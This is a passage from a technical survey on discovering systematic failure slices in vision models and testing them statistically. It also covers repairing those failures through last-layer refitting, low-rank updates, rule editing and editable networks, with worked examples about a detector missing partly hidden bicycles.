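$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(u) \mid u \in S] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(u)] > \tau$$

Here $\ell(u)$ is 1 if the model fails on example $u$ and 0 otherwise, so the two averages are error rates, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The excess for partly hidden bicycles is 12 percentage points, so they form a slice if $\tau$ is 10 points but not if it is 15.

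Some researchers instead compare the group with the examples outside it, as in *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022). If partly hidden bicycles make up 15% of all bicycles, the detector misses 7.9% of the others, and the difference grows to 14 points. When a group makes up half of the data, its difference from the rest is always twice its difference from the full set, so testers should report which comparison they used.

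### Clusters and combinations

Domino, the tool that served as a rival to AdaVision, looks for groups in three steps. It first turns each image into a vector with CLIP. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that every image belongs to one of several hidden groups and estimates the groups that make the data most likely. For image $i$ with vector $z_i$, correct label $y_i$ and predicted label $\hat y_i$, it maximises

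$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the model groups images only by what they show. A larger $\gamma$ makes it more likely to group images on which the classifier made the same mistake. To describe a group, Domino subtracts the average vector of the class from the average vector of the group and picks the closest phrase from a long list. For a group of bicycle images, the subtraction removes the concept "bicycle" and leaves whatever is unusual about the group.

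Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which slice it should find. It found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For natural images, the first phrase it gave to describe a slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice. When the slice came from the classifier's reliance on a correlated attribute, a baseline that sorted images by correct and predicted label did better than Domino. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that the tool could give users a false sense of security.

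A description can fit a group of failures without having anything to do with why the model failed. If most of the bicycles a detector missed are on a street, "on a street" describes them well, but it also describes most of the bicycles the detector found. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, deal with this by matching each cluster of hard images with the most similar cluster of easy ones and keeping the sentences that fit the hard cluster better than the easy one. This removes "on a street" but might keep "in heavy rain".

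Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2024), in *PRIME*, reverse the order and start with the descriptions. They found that images with many attributes in common can lie far apart in an embedding, while neighbours may share none. PRIME therefore has a tagging model list what each image contains and tests combinations of up to four tags. In one run, a combination counted as a failure mode if it met three conditions:

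- At least 30 images of the class had all of its tags.
- Accuracy on these images was at least 30 percentage points below the average for the class.
- Every tag was necessary, so that dropping any one of them gave a clearly easier group.

A classifier of 17 kinds of animal correctly classified 86.2% of ape images, but only 41.9% of those tagged "black", "hanging" and "branch". Images with just one or two of these tags were easier. PRIME's run covered 88,400 images and produced 132 failure modes in under five minutes. However, PRIME can't find a condition that the tagging model has no tag for.

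Tables come with ready-made tags because every column has a name. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) searches combinations of column values, starting with single values, such as "self-employed", then trying pairs, then triples. The 20 columns that gave 4,750 pairs in the earlier example also give 142,500 triples, but the search can skip most of them. If a group must have at least 30 members and only 12 applicants are self-employed homeowners, any narrower group of self-employed homeowners is also too small.

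*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies the same search to images with recorded attributes, such as a pedestrian's gender and how much of the pedestrian is hidden. *HiBug2* (2025) also skips groups that are too small, but uses other models to generate the attributes. A tester who already suspects one column doesn't need a search algorithm. For example, *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (Ghosh, Xie and Kuznetsov, 2024) compares the error rate for each job category in a bank's data with the overall rate for the same class.

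### What people conclude from a slice

Tools that cluster images rely on a person to look at each cluster and describe what the model gets wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs containing an object such as an airplane or a giraffe, and marked the ones in which a detector had missed it. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar tool, PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of missed objects. For each group, the students described a condition under which they thought the detector did worse.

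The researchers then searched for photographs that matched each description, and found at least 15 photographs for 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these photographs than on typical photographs of the object.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random missed objects | 35% |
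| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random samples was statistically significant. The verdicts on single descriptions are also uncertain, because an accuracy measured on 15 photographs can have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The comparison photographs were the 100 that best matched "a photo of" the object. These may be easier than average, which would make the gaps look larger.

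Johnson and colleagues found no significant association between the number of images in a group that fitted a description and whether the description was correct. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two tools. This is the study's most useful result, because many researchers had treated coherence, or how well one description fits the images in a group, as a sign that a slice is real.

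The tools favour images with errors, so they can form a coherent group of failures even when the model rarely fails on that kind of image. If a detector misses 20 of 400 airplanes in fog, a tool can group those 20 together as foggy failures, although the detector's miss rate in fog is only 5%. *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks slices by how consistent the mistakes are and how similar the images are, and gives less weight to very small slices. The ranking helps a tester decide what to look at first, but a high rank doesn't show that the model fails on other images of the same kind.

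The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them described each group. Among the groups from the two tools, all three descriptions agreed for only 25% and all three differed for 30%. A team can use this disagreement by collecting several descriptions of a group and testing them all.

### GH-ESD: hypotheses before groups

GH-ESD (Zhang and colleagues, December 2025, later revised) starts with written hypotheses, then measures how well each object or region in an image fits them. Scoring objects or regions individually matters for detectors because a detector may miss only one of ten cars in a photograph.

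The hypotheses come from two sources. A language model receives a description of the task and lists conditions that could cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, also describes objects in a sample of the data. The language model sorts these descriptions into attributes and values, such as "hidden by a person" or "hidden by a car", and rewrites them as further hypotheses.

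The vision-language model then looks at each marked region and answers whether it fits the hypothesis. GH-ESD reads the scores $z$ that the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no" before it answers, and computes the matching score

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 0, the matching score is 0.88. This method worked about twice as well as asking the model for a number.

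Finally, GH-ESD tests whether errors become more common as the match gets better:

1. It keeps the examples with a matching score above 0.5 and sorts them by score.
2. It slides a window along the sorted list and discards windows with too few examples, for instance fewer than five.
3. It fits a straight line to the errors in each window and records the slope.
4. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

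To evaluate the method, the researchers built a benchmark called GESD from about 12,000 public photographs. They collected the errors of four detectors and one segmentation model, which outlines objects instead of drawing boxes around them. Three computer vision researchers defined 21 slices for each task, such as "closed umbrella missed", and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them.

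The main measure was Precision@10. For each expert slice, it is the share of the ten best-matching examples in the tool's slice that really belong to the expert slice. The table also shows the same measure for five and 20 examples, averaged over the 21 detection slices:

| | HiBug2 with GPT | HiBug2 with Gemini | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision@5 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Precision@10 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
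| Precision@20 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The middle column is the fairest comparison because GH-ESD also used Gemini to write its hypotheses. GH-ESD's advantage is small for the first five examples and grows further down the list. Its hypotheses came from both the language model's general knowledge and the data, and both sources contributed. Hypotheses from general knowledge alone reached a Precision@10 of 0.62, about the same as HiBug2, while those from the data alone reached only 0.21.

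High precision doesn't guarantee a useful description. For the expert slice "person in the car missed", GH-ESD's best match was "out of focus person", with a Precision@10 of 0.9. An engineer who believed this description might buy a better camera, when the problem is probably the windscreen or the car around the person. A separate comparison of descriptions favoured GH-ESD, but the judge was Gemini, the same model that had generated GH-ESD's hypotheses. In that comparison, 74% of GH-ESD's 102 slices matched an expert slice in meaning, compared with 36% of *HiBug2*'s 3,666.

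### When the steepest slope is chance

The trend test can accept a hypothesis that is unrelated to the errors. Suppose 50 matching examples have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and a detector misses 10% of them regardless of score. The true slope is zero, but the slope of a line fitted to all 50 has a standard error of about 0.29, so it exceeds 0.2 about a quarter of the time. With 500 examples, a single fitted line would exceed 0.2 less than 2% of the time, but GH-ESD takes the steepest slope from many windows, which gives an unrelated hypothesis more chances to pass.

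The problem is worst with small windows. Five examples with scores from 0.80 to 0.84 and a single miss at 0.84 give a slope of 20, which is 100 times the threshold. If all the windows contained five examples, nearly 99% of such meaningless hypotheses would pass. The method probably uses wider windows in practice, since Zhang and colleagues report maximum slopes of only 0.84 and 1.32 for one hypothesis about partly hidden faces. But they don't report the usual width or how often the test accepts a hypothesis when errors are unrelated to the score.

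They argue that false matches don't produce a stable positive slope. But the steepest window doesn't show that the slope is stable, because the slope could be negative everywhere else. The benchmark doesn't show whether they are right either. To create a clean test, the researchers replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for everything outside the expert slices. This removed the scattered, patternless errors that a real detector also makes, which are the most likely to produce a steep slope by chance.

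The test can also reject a real failure mode. If the detector misses 40% of partly hidden bicycles whether the match is 0.6 or 0.95, the excess error is 30 points but there is no trend.

In a second version of the test, the researchers required a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between score and error, with a p-value below 0.05. This version scored 0.78 on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.77 for the slope, and still performed well when they corrected for the number of hypotheses. It is the better choice if the p-value calculation accounts for trying several window sizes. A tester who prefers the slope can shuffle the errors among the matching examples 1,000 times, compute the steepest slope each time, and accept the hypothesis only if the real slope is steeper than nearly all the shuffled ones.

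### A repair that tests the slice only indirectly

Zhang and colleagues also used one slice, "bicycle partially occluded by a person", to improve a detector. They trained it further on 3,252 photographs with bicycles, either in the ordinary way or with GroupDRO, a method that gives more weight to groups with high error. The groups depended on the type of object and on whether the photograph probably contained a partly hidden bicycle. The scores are averages over three runs:

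| | Average precision, bicycles | Average recall, bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 27.2 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary further training | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| GroupDRO with the slice | 33.6 | 47.1 |

The gain is large, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the slice. The supplement lists a learning rate of 0.00001 for ordinary training and 0.00005 for GroupDRO, so the GroupDRO detector took steps five times as large. GroupDRO also had little time to adjust its group weights, since it multiplied each one by only $\exp(0.00001 \times \text{loss})$ after every batch of 16 photographs. Over ten passes through the data, or about 2,000 batches, a group whose loss was higher by 1 would gain only about 2% in relative weight. Any emphasis on the slice must therefore have come mostly from starting every group at the same weight, regardless of its size.

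The scores also cover all bicycles, so they don't show whether the detector became better at finding the partly hidden ones. Two further runs would help, one using ordinary training at the higher learning rate and one using GroupDRO with randomly assigned groups.

### How many errors are enough

The same problem of chance arises in any search through many groups. Return to the detector that misses 10% of all bicycles, and suppose it missed 11 of the 50 in one group. If nothing were special about the group, the probability of at least 11 misses would be

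$$P(X \geq 11) = \sum_{k=11}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{50-k} \approx 0.009$$

That would be strong evidence if the tester had looked at only this group. If she looked at 40 separate groups of 50, there is a 31% chance that at least one would look this bad even if all were ordinary. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% limit by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/40 = 0.00125$. The group does not meet this limit, which would have required at least 13 misses.

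A group that fails the test can still be a real failure mode. If the detector's true miss rate for such bicycles is 22%, a sample of 50 will contain fewer than 13 misses, and so fail the test, about 70% of the time. A strict threshold during the search therefore discards many real failure modes.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The tester sorts the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and flags the first $k$ groups. With 40 groups, she does not flag a group with a probability of 0.009 if the other 39 probabilities are above 0.05. If eight groups have probabilities of 0.01 or less, she flags all eight, because $0.05 \times 8/40 = 0.01$.

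Both corrections require the tester to know how many tests she will run. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) uses α-investing, which does not. The tester starts with a small budget for false alarms, uses part of it on each test, and regains some whenever a test finds a significant result. *AutoSlicer* (2022) also tests each slice against a significance threshold and sets a minimum slice size.

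PRIME relies on large differences instead. For the apes, a group of 30 images needs at least 14 errors to count as a failure mode, which would happen by chance about once in 70,000 groups. With 100 tags, though, there are 4.1 million combinations of up to four. Most match too few images to be considered, but if 140,000 matched enough, chance alone would produce about two failure modes. Rezaei and colleagues therefore checked their findings on images that the search hadn't used. The drops in accuracy generally persisted, more reliably when the researchers required larger groups and larger drops.

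### The confirmation set

The tester can follow up the 11 misses in 50 by collecting 200 new examples of partly hidden bicycles. Suppose the detector misses 44 of them. The miss rate is again 22%, but the probability of seeing this many misses by chance is now about 0.0000005. She is testing only one hypothesis on the new examples, so a limit of 0.05 would be enough, but the probability is below even the limit of 0.00125.

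The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 17% to 28%. If her definition requires an excess of at least 5 percentage points, the failure mode is confirmed, because the whole interval lies above 15%. If it requires at least 10 points, the failure mode isn't confirmed, because the true rate could be below 20%.

She can't use the 50 original bicycles for this test, because she chose that group for its high error rate. Among 40 groups of 50 with a true error rate of 10%, the worst one will typically have about ten misses, or 20%. Testing it again on the same bicycles would give the same 20%, while new bicycles would give about 10%. Mixing the old examples with the new ones would keep some of this bias.

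The tester also has to settle the wording of the hypothesis before checking it on the confirmation set. If the hypothesis fails there and she changes "partly hidden by a person" to "partly hidden by a person in dark clothes", the set has become part of the search, and she needs new examples to test the new wording.

A good confirmation set contains every example the tester can find that fits the description of the suspected failure mode, including those the model gets right. Whoever decides whether an example fits shouldn't see the model's output, because they may be quicker to exclude examples the model got right. The examples should also be separate cases, since two hundred video frames of the same cyclist provide little more evidence than one.

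### Invalid inputs and wrong labels

These calculations assume that every failure is an error by the model. With generated inputs, the picture may instead be invalid, or the tester may have expected the wrong label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often each problem occurs. For an animal classifier, a picture of a car is invalid, but a picture of a strange-looking dog is valid if the dog is recognisable.

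They ran five generators that search for inputs a classifier gets wrong, starting from handwritten fives, house numbers showing a five, and photographs of pizza. Two people then labelled each image without being told what it was supposed to show. Where both agreed that an image was valid, the researchers checked whether it still had its original label:

| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
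|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Lighting and patches of pixels | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, by adding slight noise | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | The code from which a generative model draws | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | The early layers of a generative model | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | The curves of a digit stored as a drawing | 93% | 9% | not tested |

The results can be misleading, as with Sinvad's images of house numbers. People judged 90% of these images valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a five. In the other 91%, the generator had turned the five into another digit, so a classifier that no longer predicted "5" may have been right. This was less of a problem with the photographs, but there were only 20 per generator, all made from one class.

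The study also tested two programs for detecting invalid images automatically. Both use a network trained to reproduce ordinary images, and reject any image the network reproduces badly. Riccio and Tonella report that the programs agreed with people 78% of the time, which they consider a good match. But accepting every image would have agreed with people about 88% of the time, by the paper's figures and averaged the same way, because people judged most images valid. Of the 95 images people rejected, one program detected 40 and the other 29, so neither can replace human inspection.

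Newer generators may do better, as DILLEMA's evaluators judged that nearly all of its altered photographs still matched their original labels. A tester should still have two people label the images, both successes and failures, without seeing the model's answers. Suppose a model fails on 44 of 200 generated images, and the reviewers discard 12 of the failures and six of the successes. The failure rate then falls from 22% to about 18% (32 of 182).

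### From generated images to real ones

A failure on a valid, correctly labelled generated image may not recur on real photographs. Rezaei and colleagues tested the connection only in the other direction, from real photographs to generated images. For each of the 17 animal classes, they took two failure modes and two easy conditions that PRIME had found on real photographs, and generated 50 images for each. The classifier did worse on the images of the failure modes, so real failure modes can recur on generated images.

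Someone who uses a generator to search for failure modes needs to know what share of those it finds are real. That share can be low even if most real failure modes recur on generated images. Suppose ten out of 100 conditions are real failure modes. On generated images, the model fails under nine of these, but the generator's faults also make it fail under 18 of the other 90 conditions. Then 90% of the real failure modes recur on generated images, but only nine of the 27 apparent failure modes, or a third, are real.

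The direct evidence comes from small checks on particular findings and is mixed. In the earlier examples, real photographs supported the finding that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks. They gave only weak support for the finding that flies on flowers are confused with bees, and almost no support for CLIP's supposed reliance in the wine glass example. These checks are not enough to estimate how often findings transfer in general, so the tester has to check each one.

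The examples used to confirm a failure mode should be real, even if the search used generated ones. A researcher may have to stage a rare condition, for instance by photographing people as they push bicycles past a parked car. If staging is impossible or too dangerous, she can confirm the finding with a second generator, but she should record that nobody has observed the failure on real images.

### The record of a confirmed failure mode

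Whoever corrects the model may not have taken part in the search, so they need a record of what the tester found. For the bicycles, it could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Description | The detector misses bicycles when the person riding or pushing them hides part of the frame or a wheel |
| Error rate | 44 of 200 missed, or 22% (95% interval 17% to 28%), against 10% for all bicycles; real photographs, not used in the search |
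| Frequency in use | 300 of 2,000 bicycles in randomly chosen footage from the cars, or 15% (interval 13% to 17%) |
| Severity | The car may not brake for a cyclist directly ahead |

The description of a failure mode should let a stranger decide whether a new example fits. "Difficult bicycles" is too vague, and "partly hidden bicycles" needs a minimum, such as a tenth of the bicycle being hidden. The record should also include the model version, the detection threshold and the number of conditions the tester tried before this one.

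The tester has to estimate a condition's frequency from a random sample of ordinary use, because the confirmation set deliberately includes many partly hidden bicycles. Multiplying that frequency by the condition's error rate gives its contribution to the overall error rate. Partly hidden bicycles make up 15% of all bicycles and have a miss rate of 22%, so they account for $0.15 \times 22\% = 3.3$ percentage points of the overall miss rate of 10%, or a third of all misses. If a correction brought their miss rate down to the 7.9% of other bicycles, the overall rate would also fall to 7.9%. A condition with a miss rate of 60% that applies to one bicycle in 1,000 contributes only 0.06 points.

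The rarer condition could still deserve attention first if its consequences are worse. Severity depends on what the rest of the system does with the error. A detector that misses a bicycle in one video frame and finds it in the next delays the car's response by a fraction of a second. If the detector misses the bicycle for two seconds while the car is moving at 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres in that time.

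## Correcting the model through small changes to its weights

An engineer who has confirmed that a detector misses 22% of partly hidden bicycles needs to find the cause before she changes the model, because the repair depends on the cause. The car's software might pass the camera's colours to the model in the wrong order, or a program that converted the model to another file format might have corrupted some of its weights. The model might compute a feature that identifies partly hidden bicycles but give it too little weight in its last layer, or it might never have learned such a feature.

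### Diagnosis before repair

The easiest check is to run the same photographs through the released model and the copy in the car. If the outputs differ, something went wrong when the model was moved to the car, and the engineer can look for the error in the image pipeline and the stored weights. If the outputs match, the released model has the same failure, and she has to look at what the network learned.

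A classifier's last layer turns features into class scores:

$$z = W\,h(x) + b$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of features that the earlier layers compute for an image (2,048 numbers in ResNet-50), and $W$ and $b$ are the last layer's weights. The engineer checks whether the features contain the information she needs by freezing the earlier layers, fitting a new linear classifier to $h(x)$ and measuring its accuracy on fresh examples. She must fit it on examples in which no shortcut predicts the right answer, or the new classifier will use the shortcut too.

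Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) ran this test in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using images made of two halves. The upper half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the lower half showed the object to classify, such as a coat or a dress. During training the digit always matched the label, so the network could ignore the clothing. Its accuracy was 0% on images where the two halves conflicted, but a new linear classifier using the same network's features could still tell coats from dresses with high accuracy. The new classifier did less well on cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart. But if the digit didn't match the label in just 1% of the training images, it did almost as well on them as a network trained without digits.

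For the bicycles, the engineer could train the new classifier on the detector's features for several hundred image regions with a partly hidden bicycle and several hundred similar regions without one. Suppose the detector recognises 78% of the partly hidden bicycles in fresh photographs, and the new classifier recognises 92% with no more false alarms. The features then contain information that the last layer uses badly. If the new classifier also recognises only 78%, she should repeat the test on earlier layers before concluding that the network never learned the feature. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fitted a classifier to selected features from all layers, which significantly improved accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy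 in several standard benchmarks.

### Refitting the last layer

Suppose a network has one feature that is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another that is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. If the last layer computes 0.4 times the bird feature plus 0.6 times the background feature, a waterbird on land scores −0.2 and the network classifies it as a landbird. The bird feature is correct, but the background feature has a larger weight. In a dataset where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, the background doesn't help to predict the label, so a last layer fitted to that dataset will rely mainly on the bird feature.

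Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of 4,795 training images made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Only 240 of the images (5%) show a bird on the wrong background. A ResNet-50 trained on a version without such images correctly classified only 38.4% of the worst group, the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network classified at least 94% of each kind of bird correctly. The network had started from weights trained on ImageNet, which probably helped it recognise birds, but the researchers found similar results on other datasets without pretraining.

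Their repair takes four steps:

1. Collect examples that the network hasn't trained on, and label the group of each one.
2. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
3. Fit a new last layer to these examples, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unneeded features to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with different draws, and average the weights.

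The table compares the results with those of GroupDRO, which trains the whole network and requires group labels for the full training set. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Blond men make up 1% of the images.

| | Original network | Refitted last layer | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds, average | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
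| CelebA, worst group | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| CelebA, average | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |

The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer. Judging by the figures, accuracy on Waterbirds images with the usual background fell by four to five percentage points. If accuracy rises by 18 points on unusual backgrounds and falls by five on usual ones, the repair raises overall accuracy only when more than about 22% of the images the model is used on have an unusual background. A developer may still want the repair if errors on the unusual images are more serious.

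Refitting the last layer can't create a feature that the earlier layers don't compute. When images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained from the start on the altered images classified by shape 81.4% of the time.

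The main practical obstacle is labelling the groups, which requires knowing about the shortcut. A confirmed failure mode identifies the shortcut. Sagar and colleagues and Chegini and Feizi also retrained only the last layer after their searches, though without balancing groups in this way. Kirichenko and colleagues report that Qiu and others later removed the need for a balanced set by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss. This saves labelling, but mislabelled examples also have a high loss, so somebody should inspect the examples with the most weight.

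### Low-rank updates

If the last layer doesn't receive the right information, the engineer has to change earlier layers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does this with relatively few new numbers. It leaves a layer's weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is an $m \times n$ matrix, $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$. Training adjusts only $B$ and $A$, which together contain $r(m+n)$ numbers. Many of the matrices in the vision transformer ViT-B/16 are $768 \times 768$ and contain 589,824 weights. With $r = 8$, the update to one of these matrices has 12,288 numbers, or 2.1% as many. Updating two such matrices in each of the network's 12 blocks means training about 295,000 numbers, compared with roughly 86 million in the whole network.

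A small update can still have large effects. With $r = 1$, the update is a column $b$ times a row $a^\top$, and it changes the layer's output for an input $k$ by $b\,(a^\top k)$. The update therefore affects any input with a large component along $a$, whether or not that input is related to bicycles.

*Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) reviews uses of the method on vision models, including classifying chest diseases, detecting forged faces and outlining organs in scans. Most of these applications adapt a general model to a new task or a new kind of image. They are good evidence that low-rank updates can teach a network something new, but weaker evidence that they can remove one failure mode without changing the network's other behavior.

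The update can also teach the model a new shortcut. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies generative models, treats the update as proportional to the sum of the gradients from all training examples. It assumes that each gradient has one part that teaches the task and another that teaches whatever else the examples share. If an engineer took all her photographs of hidden bicycles in one car park, the parts that teach "car park" would add up just as the parts that teach "bicycle" do. She should therefore photograph bicycles in many places and include photographs of car parks without bicycles.

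Two recent methods restrict an update to avoid side effects. One, *X-Edit* (2026), corrects errors made by medical vision transformers, using anchor images to represent the behaviour it should preserve. It searches for weight changes in the null space of the anchors' features, the directions in which those features have no component. For a low-rank update, this would mean $BAk = 0$ for every anchor feature $k$, so the layer's output would be guaranteed to stay the same on the anchors, but not on other images. A layer with 768 inputs has no such directions left once the anchors supply 768 linearly independent feature vectors, so a method must either tolerate small changes or protect fewer images.

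*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) removes unwanted associations from individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different patches of an image. It first locates the heads that encode the unwanted attribute, then subtracts the component of their output $h$ along a direction $u$ of length one:

$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u$$

If the next operation multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$, the subtraction has the same effect as replacing $W$ with $W - (Wu)u^\top$, which is a low-rank update with $r = 1$. Removing the direction only in the located heads worked better than removing it from the network's whole representation. According to the paper, its method for locating the heads is probably not the best possible.

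### Rewriting one prediction rule

A tester may know exactly which part of an image causes a failure, such as snow on the road. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) adapted an earlier method for editing image generators so that it could make a network process snowy road as if it were ordinary road.

The method needs a pair of images that differ only in the relevant part, and a mask that marks this part. At each marked location, the features that enter the chosen layer for the snowy image are the key $k^*$. The features that leave the layer for the ordinary image are the value $v^*$. The edit changes the layer so that it maps each key to the corresponding value:

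$$\min_{\Lambda} \sum_{(i,j)} \big\lVert v^*_{ij} - f(k^*_{ij}; W') \big\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^\top$$

The sum is over the marked locations, and $f$ is the layer. The vector $d$ is the main direction of the keys for snow, and $C$ measures how strongly ordinary features vary in each direction. Only the vector $\Lambda$ is free, so this is another update with $r = 1$.

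$C$ limits how much the edit changes the output for ordinary features. Suppose there are two directions, and ordinary features are 100 times stronger in the first than in the second, as measured by $C$. The snow direction is $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. Without $C$, the edit would change the output for an ordinary feature $(1, 0)$ by 60% as much as for snow. With $C$, the edit uses $C^{-1}d = (0.006, 0.8)$ instead of $d$, and the change for the ordinary feature falls to about 0.9% of the change for snow.

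Santurkar and colleagues made one such pair by replacing the road under a police van with a snow texture, then edited VGG16, an image classifier from 2014. The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, but fine-tuning on the same example didn't. On the 246 ImageNet test images that contained snow, such as pictures of skis, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images.

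In another experiment, researchers edited a version of CLIP that labelled household objects "iPod" when someone attached a piece of paper with that word to them. An edit based on one image corrected all the errors in their test. Fine-tuning corrected many of the errors with the right settings, but it typically made the model worse in other ways. For example, the model began to associate the word "iPod" with the object in the training image.

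For a larger test, the researchers used software to find objects and surfaces in ImageNet and in a dataset of places, then changed their appearance, for example by turning wheels to wood. They considered only images that the model had classified correctly before the change, and computed

$$\text{errors corrected} = \frac{N_{\text{pre}} - N_{\text{post}}}{N_{\text{pre}}}$$

where $N_{\text{pre}}$ and $N_{\text{post}}$ are the numbers of altered images that the model got wrong before and after the edit. If wooden wheels cause 40 errors and the edit corrects 25 of them but causes 15 new ones among the other altered images, the result is $(40-30)/40 = 25\%$. A negative result means that the edit caused more errors than it corrected.

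Editing with three pairs of images from one class, such as cars, also reduced errors in other classes, often by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the training class but typically caused more errors than it corrected in the others. This difference is the strongest argument for rewriting a rule, because a failure mode such as "vehicles on snow" often covers many classes.

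The method still needs more than three pairs of images, because its settings have to be chosen. Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer and other settings using 30% of the remaining altered images, including images from the other classes, and rejected settings that lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 0.25%. They chose the fine-tuning settings the same way, so the comparison is fair. An engineer with only three pairs, however, would have to guess the settings. The edit can also be wrong for some classes, since treating snow as road may help with cars but could harm a class that people recognise partly by its snow.

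### Networks trained for later editing

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, tried to make later repairs easier by preparing the network for them during training. Their basic edit takes gradient steps on one misclassified image until the network gives it the right label. At each training step, they simulated such an edit and added two penalties to the usual loss:

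$$L = L_{\text{base}} + c_{\text{edit}} L_{\text{edit}} + c_{\text{loc}} L_{\text{loc}}$$

$L_{\text{edit}}$ is high if the edit fails within a set number of steps. $L_{\text{loc}}$ is high if the edit changes the network's predictions on other images.

In one experiment, they corrected an ImageNet classifier on 1,000 unusually difficult photographs, one at a time, starting from the unedited network each time. Correcting one photograph in the ordinary network changed its error rate on 50,000 test images by 4.54 percentage points on average, equivalent to about 2,270 images. Further training without the two penalties reduced this to 1.62 points, and the best version with the penalties reduced it to 0.146 points, or 73 images. Even so, 73 new errors are a lot to accept for correcting one photograph, and the edit is worthwhile only if it also corrects many similar images or the original mistake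 is very serious.

When the researchers edited the network on one image and tested it on the most similar image in the test set, it gave the new label about 86% of the time. This shows that the edits usually carried over to similar images, but not whether the new label was right for the second image.

A similar conflict appears in models that take both images and text. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that several editing methods reliably correct single recognition errors but trade off success on related inputs against preserving unrelated behaviour. After the edits, most answers to questions that depended on the corrected knowledge stayed the same.

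In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) tested language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on correcting learned errors in image classifiers. For each correction, the language model received the classifier's responses to eight images with the desired label and to 64 images whose predictions should stay the same. It could read and change the classifier's weights but couldn't use gradients. The tasks included correcting a confusion between two classes and fixing misclassified sketches in a classifier that otherwise did well. Other tasks moved a concept to a new class, such as assigning a bird species to the opposite category.

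The main score is the share of targeted errors corrected minus the share of other correct predictions broken. On ordinarily trained networks, the two main editors scored between 0.44 and 0.67 on confusions and between 0.72 and 0.82 on sketches. Nearly all their edits changed the last layer, and Claude's edits were typically updates with $r = 1$ that affected only two classes.

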